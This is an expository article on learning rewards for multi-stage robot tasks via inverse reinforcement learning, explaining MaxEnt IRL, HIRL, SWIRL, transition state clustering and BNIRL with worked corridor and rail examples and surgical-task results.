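# Learning rewards for long tasks by splitting them into sub-goals

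## Why one reward is hard to learn for a task with several stages

In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from recordings of someone doing a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL starts from the behaviour instead, so nobody has to specify the reward by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018) name this advantage in the opening line of their survey of the field. A robot can then practise using the inferred reward, including in situations that the recordings never covered.

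The approach suits tasks with one goal, but many tasks people want robots to do have several goals in a fixed order. A surgical robot that flattens a sheet of gauze has to reach the loose edge, grip it, lift it and pull it tight. A car parking parallel to the kerb pulls up beside the gap, then backs in. One line of research handles such tasks by cutting the recordings between stages, fitting a simple reward to each piece, and joining the pieces into a single way of acting.

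### States, actions and Q-values

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL* (the letters stand for hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning), use the version with a time limit:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, P, R, T \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P$ the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $R(s,a)$ the reward, and $T$ the number of time steps. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state, and this condition matters a great deal for staged tasks.

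A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or odds over the actions, in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Anyone who has the correct Q-function has an optimal policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest value. Q-learning estimates these values from trial runs, called rollouts, without a model of $P$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects one entry:

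$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than near ones.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In IRL, the learner is given the whole MDP except $R$, along with demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the task by an expert. It must find an $R$ that makes those runs look optimal, but far too many rewards would do this. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

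Later work has pinned down how large the surplus is. The result is cleanest for an expert who chooses actions at random with odds proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ also includes a bonus for keeping options open. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a theorem that goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same policy exactly when some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

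$$R_1(s,a) - R_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\right]$$

The extra terms add $\Phi$ of the state the agent leaves and subtract the discounted $\Phi$ of the state it enters. Along any trajectory they cancel, leaving only $\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) covers the case with a time limit, where for any table of state values that ends at zero, exactly one reward yields both the expert's policy and those values.

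The reward is also ambiguous in states the expert never visits, where *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that changing it does not affect the demonstrations. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless, but only if the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026). If a run ends on success, adding one point per step rewards the agent for delaying success.

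Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Someone who only wants to copy the expert therefore does not need to identify the reward. But Krishnan and colleagues point out that rewards with the same best policy can differ in how long an agent takes to find that policy. The case for splitting a task rests on this difference, because we can choose, among such rewards, one that is easy to learn from.

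### Maximum entropy IRL

HIRL and its successor SWIRL (sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning) both use one particular way of choosing. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for odds over whole trajectories that reproduce the expert's average features (measured properties of states, such as position or distance to a target) and express no other preference. The principle of maximum entropy singles out one such distribution. For a trajectory $\tau$,

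$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left( \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

Two trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. With a linear reward $R = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $f$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights, fitting means raising the log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ of the demonstrations. Its gradient is a plain difference:

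$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \bar{f}_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[f\right]$$

The first term is the expert's total for each feature in a run, averaged over the demonstrations, and the second is the same average under the current model. If the expert spends more time near the target than the model predicts, the weight on nearness goes up. Fitting stops when the two averages match.

The formula for $P(\tau)$ is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities and assume that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Most of the computation goes into the second term of the gradient, which requires the model's visit frequencies under the current weights. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the task, so their algorithm works backwards from the possible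 end states and then forwards from the start instead of listing paths. It still has to repeat the whole computation at every gradient step, and it needs the transition probabilities $P$ or an estimate of them.

Their test case was route choice by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The fitted model's most likely route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that minimised travel time. Each trip had a single destination. Given that destination, the model needed only the taxi's position on the network to predict the next turn.

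### A corridor with two errands

In a small example of a task with sequential goals, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except at the ends, where it can only move back inwards. It must visit cell 1 and then cell 5, and it earns a single point when it has done both. The shortest route is 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which takes six moves.

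The first problem is that the reward comes late. The agent earns nothing until it finishes both errands, so a Q-table that starts at zero stays at zero until then. An agent that moves at random needs 28 moves on average to succeed for the first time. That is tolerable, but the number grows with the square of the corridor's length. In a corridor of 41 cells with the start in the middle, the shortest route is ten times as long, at 60 moves, and the random agent needs a hundred times as many moves, 2,800. One success is also not enough, because the Q-learning update passes value back only one step at a time. If an agent repeated the shortest route on the five-cell corridor, the value of its first move would not change until the sixth success. Real tasks can have a much longer gap between an action and its reward. Krishnan and colleagues give the example of surgical stitching, where the final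 concern is the volume of the scar but the useful thing to practise is each stitch.

The second problem is that the task requires memory. The agent has to go left at cells 3 and 2 on the way to cell 1, and right at both on the way back. A policy that sees only the position and always makes the same choice at each cell will fail. If it goes left at both cells, the agent moves between cells 1 and 2 forever. If it goes right at cell 3, the agent never reaches cell 1. Choosing randomly at cells 2 and 3 helps a little, but even with the best probabilities, the agent completes the six-move route only one time in sixteen. Counting moves (left twice, then right four times) would work until a move went wrong, after which the count would no longer match the agent's position.

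One bit of memory removes the conflict. Let the bit be 0 until the agent has visited cell 1, and 1 afterwards. A state is now a pair, cell and bit, which makes 5 × 2 = 10 states, although the pair of cell 1 and bit 0 never occurs because the bit flips on arrival. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again and Q-learning applies unchanged. With a discount of 0.9 the correct values at cell 3 are these:

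| State | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, bit 0 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Cell 3, bit 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The preference reverses with the bit. A table indexed by position alone has to force both rows into one.

Krishnan and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of this problem, a grid with two goals on either side of a narrow passage, where the second goal gives a reward only after the agent has visited the first. An agent trained by Q-learning on the grid coordinates made mistakes in the passage, which it has to cross in more than one stage of the task.

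### What a single reward on position can and cannot express

The same gap in the state also undermines reward inference. Suppose MaxEnt IRL receives the six-move demonstration and can give each cell its own weight, the most general form of reward that depends only on position. The table lists the number of visits to each cell on the demonstrated route and on three other routes of the same length that never complete the task.

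| Route | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (demonstrated) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three failures | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row equals the first, so a learner that mixed the three failures in equal parts would match the expert's average features perfectly and never complete the task. The guarantee behind feature matching does not apply here because it assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features, and a reward for doing things in order is not a function of position.

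The demonstration's total reward is the average of the three failures' totals, so whatever the weights, at least one failure scores as high as the demonstration. Under MaxEnt IRL, the demonstration's probability is then the geometric mean of the failures' probabilities, which cannot exceed a third of the remaining probability, so the demonstrated route can never have a probability above one quarter.

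A reward can give the demonstration a higher probability if its features include the bit. Of the 36 possible six-move paths, only the demonstrated one arrives at cell 5 with the bit at 1. A weight of 6 on that state and zero on the other nine gives the demonstration a probability of about 92 per cent.

We can sometimes infer how much memory a task needs from an expert's behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study tasks such as patrolling four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. They describe the reward with a reward machine, a small automaton whose nodes record progress through the task. They combine it with the MDP by pairing every state with every node, just as the corridor example pairs cells with a bit. They prove that if an expert's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories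 must lead to different nodes. In the corridor, the expert goes left at cell 3 at the start but right at cell 3 after visiting cell 1, so the reward machine needs at least two nodes, and one bit is enough to represent two.

The lemma assumes that the states are already labelled with the relevant events ("this cell belongs to room A"). *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops that assumption and infers the labels along with the machine, but it requires a finite set of states and the expert's policy for every history up to a sufficient length. A robot with continuous joint angles and five or fifteen demonstrations is far from meeting those conditions. HIRL and SWIRL avoid them by making stronger assumptions about the structure of the task.

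### The split as a proxy task

SWIRL calls a task that has been split into stages a proxy task. It consists of $k$ MDPs with the same states, actions and dynamics. The sub-MDP of stage $i$ has its own local reward $R_i$ and transition region $\rho_i \subseteq S$, the set of states in which the stage counts as finished. The agent collects $R_1$ until it enters $\rho_1$, then $R_2$ until it enters $\rho_2$, and so on up to $\rho_k$. It succeeds if it reaches all the regions in sequence within the time limit $T$. Krishnan and colleagues had already sketched the same idea in HIRL as a family of sub-tasks that differ only in reward and stopping rule.

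For the corridor, $k = 2$, with $\rho_1 = \{1\}$ and $\rho_2 = \{5\}$. Natural local rewards are $R_1(s) = -(s-1)^2$ and $R_2(s) = -(s-5)^2$, where $s$ is the cell number. During the first stage, a step from cell 3 to cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and a step to cell 4 gives −9, so the agent gets a signal about direction on its first move instead of after its sixth. However, the rewards must apply in order. Adding them gives $-2(s-3)^2 - 8$, which is highest at cell 3, where the agent started. Keeping them separate requires a progress index, a number in the state that records how many sub-goals the agent has reached in order. The corridor's bit is the progress index for a task with one intermediate sub-goal.

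The word "proxy" is apt. The real reward in these problems is usually a bare signal of success or failure, and the proxy task stands in for it because it is easier to optimise. A policy that does well on the proxy does well on the real task only so far as reaching the regions in order is what success consists of. SWIRL adds four assumptions to make the stand-in learnable from a few demonstrations:

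- Every demonstration succeeds. The method has no use for a failed attempt, even one that would show what to avoid.
- Every demonstration visits the transition regions in the same order. This excludes tasks like laying a table, where the fork may come before the knife or after it.
- Each local reward is quadratic, $R_i(s) = -(s-s_0)^\top C\,(s-s_0)$, with a centre $s_0$ and a matrix $C$ that sets how much deviation in each direction costs ($C$ is positive semi-definite, so deviation never pays). Such a reward can pull the agent towards a point or a line. It cannot mark off an obstacle in the middle of open space.
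- The transition regions are approximately ellipsoids that do not overlap, so that a simple test on the current state can tell when a stage is over.

The corridor meets all four conditions. The third is the most restrictive for physical tasks, because the right reward for a stage may depend on contact, force or obstacles in ways that no single bowl-shaped function captures. How well such a function works then depends heavily on which measurements make up the state. In the gauze task, SWIRL's state includes the gripper's position, the load on the robot's wrist and a visual measure of flatness.

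The idea of treating a sub-task as its own MDP comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning. According to Krishnan and colleagues, Dietterich formalised it in 2000 in a method called MAXQ. In 2007, Kolter and colleagues applied it to learning from demonstrations, using a hierarchy that people supplied. HIRL and SWIRL were designed to find the stages from the demonstrations instead.

The work has three steps. The first finds the sub-goals by identifying an ordered list of transition regions in the demonstrations, which divide each demonstration into segments. The second fits a local reward to each set of corresponding segments, using MaxEnt IRL or a simpler method. The third joins the stages by training either one policy that keeps track of progress or a chain of policies that run in sequence. In principle, the first two steps could be a single inference, since a good cut leaves each segment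 easy to explain with a simple reward. SWIRL keeps them separate so that each can use different features. Camera features, for example, may be excellent for detecting the end of a stage but work poorly in a quadratic reward.

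## Finding sub-goals from changes in motion

HIRL and SWIRL both find sub-goals with transition state clustering (TSC). It relies on the fact that people usually change how they move when they finish a stage of a task. For example, someone reaching for an object slows down near it and then closes their hand. A single recording contains many such changes, and some are only hesitations or corrections. But a change that recurs at about the same place in every recording probably marks the end of a stage.

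Krishnan and colleagues first published the method in 2015, for recordings of surgical tasks performed with a remotely operated robot. Murali and colleagues extended it to visual features in 2016. *Transition state clustering* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account.

### The procedure

SWIRL's version has six steps:

1. Slide a short window along each demonstration and subtract the window's first state from every state in it. A window of $\ell$ steps ending at time $t$ becomes $[0,\; s_{t-\ell+1}-s_{t-\ell},\; \dots,\; s_t-s_{t-\ell}]$, which records how the state moved but not where the movement began.
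2. Pool the windows from all demonstrations and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This model treats the data as draws from several bell-shaped clusters, called components, each with its own centre and spread.
3. Label each window with its most likely component. Wherever the label changes from one window to the next, mark a candidate transition and record its state and time.
4. Pool the candidates from all demonstrations and fit a second mixture, which groups them by state and time.
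5. Drop any cluster that lacks a candidate from every demonstration.
6. Draw an ellipsoid around each surviving cluster, tight enough that no two overlap, and put the ellipsoids in order of time. These are the transition regions $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$.

HIRL follows the same outline, but its published algorithm has no pruning step.

Suppose three people each slide a gripper along a rail, quickly at first and then slowly. The table gives the gripper's position in centimetres.

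| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Demonstration B | −1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Demonstration C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

With a window of one step, each window is a single number, the distance moved since the previous time. These distances are 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 in A and B. In C they are 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 1, 1, because the third person paused at 7 cm. Suppose the first mixture has two components of equal spread, a fast one centred on 3 and a slow one centred on about 0.9, the average of eight 1s and one 0. The pause is closer to the slow centre, so it gets the slow label.

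The label changes once in A, at 12 cm (time 4), and once in B, at 11 cm (time 4). In C it changes three times: at 7 cm when the pause begins (time 2) and when it ends (time 3), and at 13 cm (time 5). Someone with only demonstration C would have three possible cuts and no way to tell which one mattered.

The second mixture groups the five candidates into two clusters, one around 12 cm and one at 7 cm. The pruning step keeps the first because it has one candidate from each demonstration, and removes the second because both of its candidates come from C. The remaining positions have a mean of 12 cm and a standard deviation of about 0.8 cm, which gives a 95 per cent region from 10.4 to 13.6 cm. If the end of the recording counts as the final sub-goal, the task has two stages.

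### Why a mixture component describes linear motion

A Gaussian mixture looks like a tool for grouping points, but here it also serves as a rough model of movement. Krishnan and colleagues explain why in HIRL's appendix. Suppose that near some state $\mu$ the next state is a linear function of the present one plus noise, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ has unit variance. Suppose also that the states visited there have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Then each pair of successive states is Gaussian as well:

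$$\begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu \\ A\mu \end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma A^\top \\ A\Sigma & A\Sigma A^\top + I \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

Multiplying the lower-left block by the inverse of the upper-left block gives the matrix that predicts $x_{t+1}$ from $x_t$. This matrix is $A\Sigma\Sigma^{-1} = A$, so a Gaussian fitted to pairs of states contains the linear rule. More complicated motion needs several Gaussians, each with its own $A$, and a move from one component to another suggests that the rule has changed. TSC needs only the time of the change, so it doesn't have to extract $A$. Krishnan and colleagues consider this essential when there are few demonstrations, because a full model of the dynamics would need far more data.

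The derivation and the 2017 version of TSC both use raw states. When SWIRL subtracts the first state, each component instead relates a displacement to the earlier displacements in the window. In the rail example, with a window of one step, a component is a typical speed.

With raw states, a component also has a location, so the label can change partway through a steady movement just because the position has changed. Krishnan and colleagues saw something like this when they tracked the corner of a square that turned one way for ten steps and then back. A mixture over windows, limited to two components, cut the path into three equal pieces and missed the reversal. The full method, which set the number of components automatically, found the reversal but cut the path into four pieces.

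HIRL's appendix also describes an expert whose recordings would fit the method exactly. This expert uses a chain of feedback controllers, each of which pushes the system towards one target $\mu_i$ with a force proportional to the remaining distance. Let $\hat{x} = x - \mu_i$ be that distance, $A_r$ and $B_r$ the robot's own linear dynamics, and $C_i$ the strength of the correction. Then

$$\hat{x}(t+1) = (A_r - B_r C_i)\,\hat{x}(t) + W(t)$$

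where $W(t)$ is noise. (The equation assumes that the robot would stay at $\mu_i$ if nothing pushed it.) If the controller is stable, $\hat{x}$ shrinks towards zero. The expert switches to the next target when $\hat{x}^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} \hat{x}$ falls below a threshold, that is, on entering an ellipsoid around $\mu_i$. The recordings then contain a series of linear motions whose end points scatter around the targets, and TSC looks for exactly this pattern.

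Suppose a controller halves the distance to its target at every step, and the expert changes the target when the gripper is within 1 cm of it. Starting at 0 with a target of 12 cm, the gripper moves to 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 cm. The target then changes to 20 cm, and the gripper moves to about 15.6 cm. The steps shrink from 6 cm to 0.75 cm and then jump to 4.4 cm. Both stages have the same multiplier, one half, so this would not be a transition under HIRL's formal definition, which requires a change in $A$. A mixture can still detect it because each component has its own mean as well as its own slope.

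### How many clusters

An ordinary Gaussian mixture needs the number of components in advance, but TSC is supposed to find the number of stages itself. Niekum and Barto had raised the same problem in reinforcement learning in *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery*. Methods that treat individual states or regions as sub-goals do not determine how many distinct skills a task needs, and many sub-goals may belong to a single skill.

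TSC uses the same tool as Niekum and Barto, a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over ways of dividing data into clusters. One way to picture it is to break pieces off a stick of length 1. The length of piece $i$ is the share of the data in cluster $i$:

$$V_i \sim \text{Beta}(1, \alpha), \qquad \theta_i = V_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - V_j)$$

Each $V_i$ is the fraction of the remaining stick that breaks off, and it averages $1/(1+\alpha)$. SWIRL uses a prior weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, so the first cluster takes about 91 per cent of the data on average, the second 8 per cent and the third less than 1 per cent. Under this prior, 100 points fall into about 1.5 clusters on average. The model adds more clusters only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the prior.

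The user still has to choose $\alpha$ and a prior for the shape of the clusters. Krishnan and colleagues tuned these settings once for all of SWIRL's tasks, and for HIRL they used the defaults of an existing software package. The pruning rule can also affect the final number of clusters as much as the Dirichlet process does. On recordings of surgical stitching, the 2017 version found 23 clusters and then discarded 11 because they covered too few demonstrations.

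Krishnan and colleagues fitted the model with variational inference, which approximates an intractable probability distribution by adjusting a simpler one to fit it. In their tests, TSC took about six times as long as a plain Gaussian mixture but ran more than 100 times faster than an autoregressive hidden Markov model, which learns a linear rule for each kind of motion and the odds of switching between them. They fitted the hidden Markov model by repeated random sampling.

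### Windows, pruning and repeated attempts

Longer windows smooth out slow drifts in the motion, but they blur the boundaries. In demonstration A, a window of three steps would move the mark from 12 to 13 cm, because a window resembles the slow component only once most of its steps are slow. Krishnan and colleagues, who chose a window length of 3, found the same trade-off in simulation, where longer windows did better when slow disturbances were large and worse when they were small.

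The pruning threshold involves a similar trade-off. The 2017 version keeps a cluster if it contains candidates from at least a fraction $\rho$ of the demonstrations (distinct from the regions $\rho_i$). Krishnan and colleagues set this threshold to 80 per cent for surgical recordings and 30 per cent for their main simulated comparison. Higher thresholds helped when measurement noise was heavy but reduced accuracy when there was little noise. SWIRL's rule amounts to a threshold of 100 per cent, so it discards a sub-goal if even one demonstrator skips it.

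Pruning cannot restore a transition that the first pass missed, so TSC assumes that this pass finds every true transition in every demonstration, even if it also marks false ones. The first pass therefore has to mark too many transitions and leave the later steps to remove the excess. Those steps cannot remove a change that occurs in every demonstration but is unrelated to the goal, and HIRL ended up with too many sub-goals in its Maze and Pinball tests.

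Repeated attempts at the same step cause a different problem, because each one looks like a new stage. For example, a surgeon may try two or three times to insert a needle. The 2017 version stretches or compresses successive segments in time so that they line up, then merges them if they follow nearly the same path. Krishnan and colleagues counted 25 instances of such repetition in 30 recordings of knot tying. The published algorithms for HIRL and SWIRL do not include this merging step.

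### Features and clustering order

The changes the method can detect depend on the choice of features. SWIRL recovered all four stages of the gauze task from 15 demonstrations. Wrist load, sheet flatness and tool height each showed some of the boundaries between stages, so a segmenter that used only one of these signals could have missed a stage.

Sometimes subtracting one state from another gives nothing meaningful, or the features have very different scales. HIRL and SWIRL can then use a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two states. HIRL's example is

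$$\kappa(\omega_i, \omega_j) = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert \omega_i - \omega_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma} \right)$$

The program computes this score for every pair of states in the demonstrations. It uses the main directions of variation in the resulting matrix as new coordinates and looks for transitions there. In these coordinates, motion that curves in the original state space can look close to linear. SWIRL used this method with $\sigma = 0.1$ for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its arm above the horizontal.

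The 2017 version also divides the clustering of candidates into three rounds. It groups them first by the robot's position, then by sensor readings within each position group, and finally by time. Time is needed because a path can cross itself, as when a robot tracing a figure of eight passes through the middle twice and only the time distinguishes the two visits. Krishnan and colleagues gave time and position separate rounds because they had found it hard to put the two on a common scale.

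They tested this design on 28 recordings of needle passing and 39 of suturing, which experts had already divided into standard surgical gestures. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of TSC's clusters that contained exactly one of the experts' transitions. The second is the share of the experts' transitions that fell inside exactly one cluster.

| Version of TSC | Needle passing | Suturing |
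|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83%, 74% | 73%, 66% |
| Robot motion only | 87%, 62% | 68%, 61% |
| Video features only | 62%, 69% | 21%, 39% |
| All features in one round of clustering | 28%, 34% | 51%, 52% |
| Velocity marker in place of the mixture | 71%, 70% | 48%, 57% |

Clustering everything in one round gave much worse results, especially for needle passing. Krishnan and colleagues say in their abstract that TSC finds 83 and 73 per cent of expert-annotated transitions, but by the paper's own definitions, the measure closest to that share is the second one, which gives 74 and 66 per cent. These scores also relied on video features that people produced by watching the recordings and marking each grasp and needle insertion by hand.

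The experts' labels aren't a definitive guide to where a stage ends, either. In recordings of someone cutting a circle out of gauze, TSC kept seven clusters, while people had marked six transitions. The extra cluster fell between cutting a notch and starting the main cut. A person might call both actions cutting, but the tool moves differently in each.

### Which marker to use

The first pass can use any rule that marks possible transitions. The simplest rules look for a change in the velocity's direction. In the rail example, such a rule would miss the boundary near 12 cm, because the gripper slows down there without turning back. No later step could recover the missed boundary. On the figure of eight, a velocity rule marked only the far left of the path, where the motion reverses, while a windowed mixture marked that point and both passes through the crossing. Krishnan and colleagues regard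 both results as reasonable, since each follows from its method's assumptions.

The choice of method matters more when measurements are noisy. Krishnan and colleagues simulated a ball that falls from a height of 122.5, bounces at 20 and falls again. With perfect measurements, the velocity, acceleration and windowed mixture rules all found the bounce, as did a mixture of linear rules of motion. A mixture fitted to single states missed it, because a single state gives little information about how the motion continues. When they added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 10, the velocity and acceleration rules produced false transitions. The windowed mixture performed better but still produced some, and clustering across five trajectories gave an accurate segmentation. With twice as much noise, TSC still found the bounce in four of the five trajectories.

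The researchers also compared TSC with other ways of finding linear segments in a larger simulation, in which a point moved between three random goals. They repeated the test for 20 sets of goals, with 50 demonstrations each. At the highest level of slow disturbance, TSC was 49 per cent more accurate than the alternatives. With only a little measurement noise, it was about as accurate as the autoregressive hidden Markov model. The comparison favours TSC because the simulated paths consisted of straight segments in a fixed order, as TSC assumes, and because the researchers chose its window length and pruning threshold from results on the same kind of task.

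SWIRL tests the markers more directly, by scoring each one on how well a robot learns afterwards. Krishnan and colleagues compared the windowed mixture with rules based on velocity direction and on changes in linear dynamics. They used simulated parallel parking with five demonstrations and the acrobot with 15, and measured average reward as the number of rollouts grew. The mixture was the most reliable across both tasks, but two tasks give only modest support for making it the default. The surgical recordings also support the mixture, since replacing it with a velocity marker lowered all four scores.

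### Knowing the stage without seeing the future

A segmenter that works well on recordings may still be useless during learning. TSC uses the whole recording to segment a demonstration. During a rollout, the reward depends on the current stage, so the robot must identify that stage at every step using only the data collected so far.

SWIRL therefore requires what it calls a Markov segmentation. The next stage $i_{t+1}$ must depend only on the current state $s_t$ and the current stage $i_t$:

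$$i_{t+1} = M(s_t, i_t)$$

Transition regions meet this condition because the robot leaves stage $i$ exactly when its state lies in $\rho_i$. The stage number then serves the same purpose as the corridor's bit. For example, a gripper that has reached 12 cm on the rail stays in stage 2 even if it slips back to 9 cm.

Many segmenters fail this condition. Hidden Markov models are usually fitted by labeling each moment using the observations before and after it. The loop-merging step in the 2017 version compares each attempt with the next, so it cannot classify the first until the second is over. If a reward depended on such labels, the robot could not compute it while acting.

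Even a rule that uses only the past to decide when a stage ends can require too much memory. Suppose a stage ended when the gripper had spent 20 of the last 100 steps near a clip. To check this, the robot would have to remember all 100 steps. The decision problem's state would then have to include them, and the number of possible states would grow exponentially with the length of the memory. A Markov segmentation adds only the stage number to the state.

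TSC's marker does not meet the condition, since it needs data from the next window to mark a change. This is not a problem because SWIRL uses the marker only on completed demonstrations and gives the learning robot only the finished regions.

The regions cover an interval of time as well as a part of the state space, and HIRL checks both when it updates progress. In the rail example, the three transitions happened at times 4, 4 and 5, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 3.4 to 5.3. Taken literally, HIRL's check would give no credit to a robot that reached 12 cm at time 7, although a robot early in learning will often be slower than the expert. SWIRL's learning algorithm checks only the state, so a robot that arrives late still gets credit.

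## Finding sub-goals from the demonstrator's choices

Transition state clustering cuts a recording where the motion changes, regardless of why it changes. Someone who walks around a wall to reach a door turns at least once, and a motion segmenter may mark each turn as the end of a stage, even though the person had the same goal throughout.

Other methods look for the sub-goal that would make each action sensible. Turning at the corner of a wall makes sense for a person heading for the door, so one sub-goal explains the whole walk. These methods find the split and the rewards in a single calculation, because a step belongs to a stage if that stage's reward explains it. Much of this work builds on the model in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012), usually abbreviated to BNIRL.

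### A reward at a single state

In BNIRL each sub-goal $g$ is one state, and its reward is a positive constant there and zero everywhere else:

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is even simpler than SWIRL's quadratic one. The model needs many sub-goals to represent complicated behaviour, and it puts no limit on their number. Michini and How also allow a sub-goal to be a set of states that share the same features, such as every state in which a gripper is closed.

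The demonstrator need not act perfectly. In state $s$ and with sub-goal $g$ in mind, they choose action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a \mid g)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a' \mid g)\}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a \mid g)$ is the Q-function for the reward $R_g$. This is the softmax rule. If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator picks the best action more and more reliably. MaxEnt IRL applies a similar exponential to the reward of a whole trajectory, whereas this rule scores one action at a time.

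In the five-cell corridor, if the sub-goal is $d$ cells away, the Q-values of moving towards it and away from it differ by $c\gamma^d$, so the rule gives odds of $\exp(\beta c \gamma^d)$ in favour of moving towards it. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and $\beta = 3$, an agent one cell from its sub-goal moves towards it 94 per cent of the time.

### Grouping the steps

The model must also decide which steps share a sub-goal. Michini and How use the Chinese restaurant process, which is another way to picture the Dirichlet process behind transition state clustering. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to sit where others already sit. Here the customers are the recorded steps, each a pair of state and action, and the tables are the sub-goals. If $n_j$ of the other $N-1$ steps already belong to sub-goal $j$, the next step joins them with probability

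$$\frac{n_j}{N - 1 + \alpha}$$

and starts a new sub-goal with probability $\alpha/(N-1+\alpha)$. The concentration $\alpha$ controls how readily new sub-goals appear.

The number of possible groupings grows too fast with the length of the recording to check them all, so BNIRL uses Gibbs sampling. It starts from an arbitrary grouping, then repeatedly picks one unknown and redraws it at random from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws follow the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers.

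Suppose there are seven steps and the sampler has reached the last. Four of the other six belong to sub-goal A and two to sub-goal B, and the concentration is 1. The demonstrator's action at the last step has probability 0.1 if they were heading to A, 0.9 if they were heading to B, and 0.5 if they were heading to a newly drawn sub-goal.

| Choice | Weight from the grouping | Likelihood of the action | Product | Probability |
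|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Sub-goal B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| New sub-goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The step will probably join B, even though A has twice as many steps. But the sampler draws at random, so about one time in three it will choose something other than B.

It also redraws the location of each sub-goal, given the set $I_j$ of steps now assigned to it:

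$$P(g_j \mid \text{steps}) \propto P(g_j) \prod_{i \in I_j} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_j)$$

Michini and How print a sum over the steps in this formula, but if the actions are independent given the sub-goal, it should be a product, as in later work. Given the three moves right from cells 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor, with the settings above and every cell equally likely beforehand, the sub-goal is cell 5 with probability 63 per cent and cell 4 with probability 35 per cent. Cell 4 is less likely because an agent with that sub-goal would have had no reason to prefer moving right once it got there.

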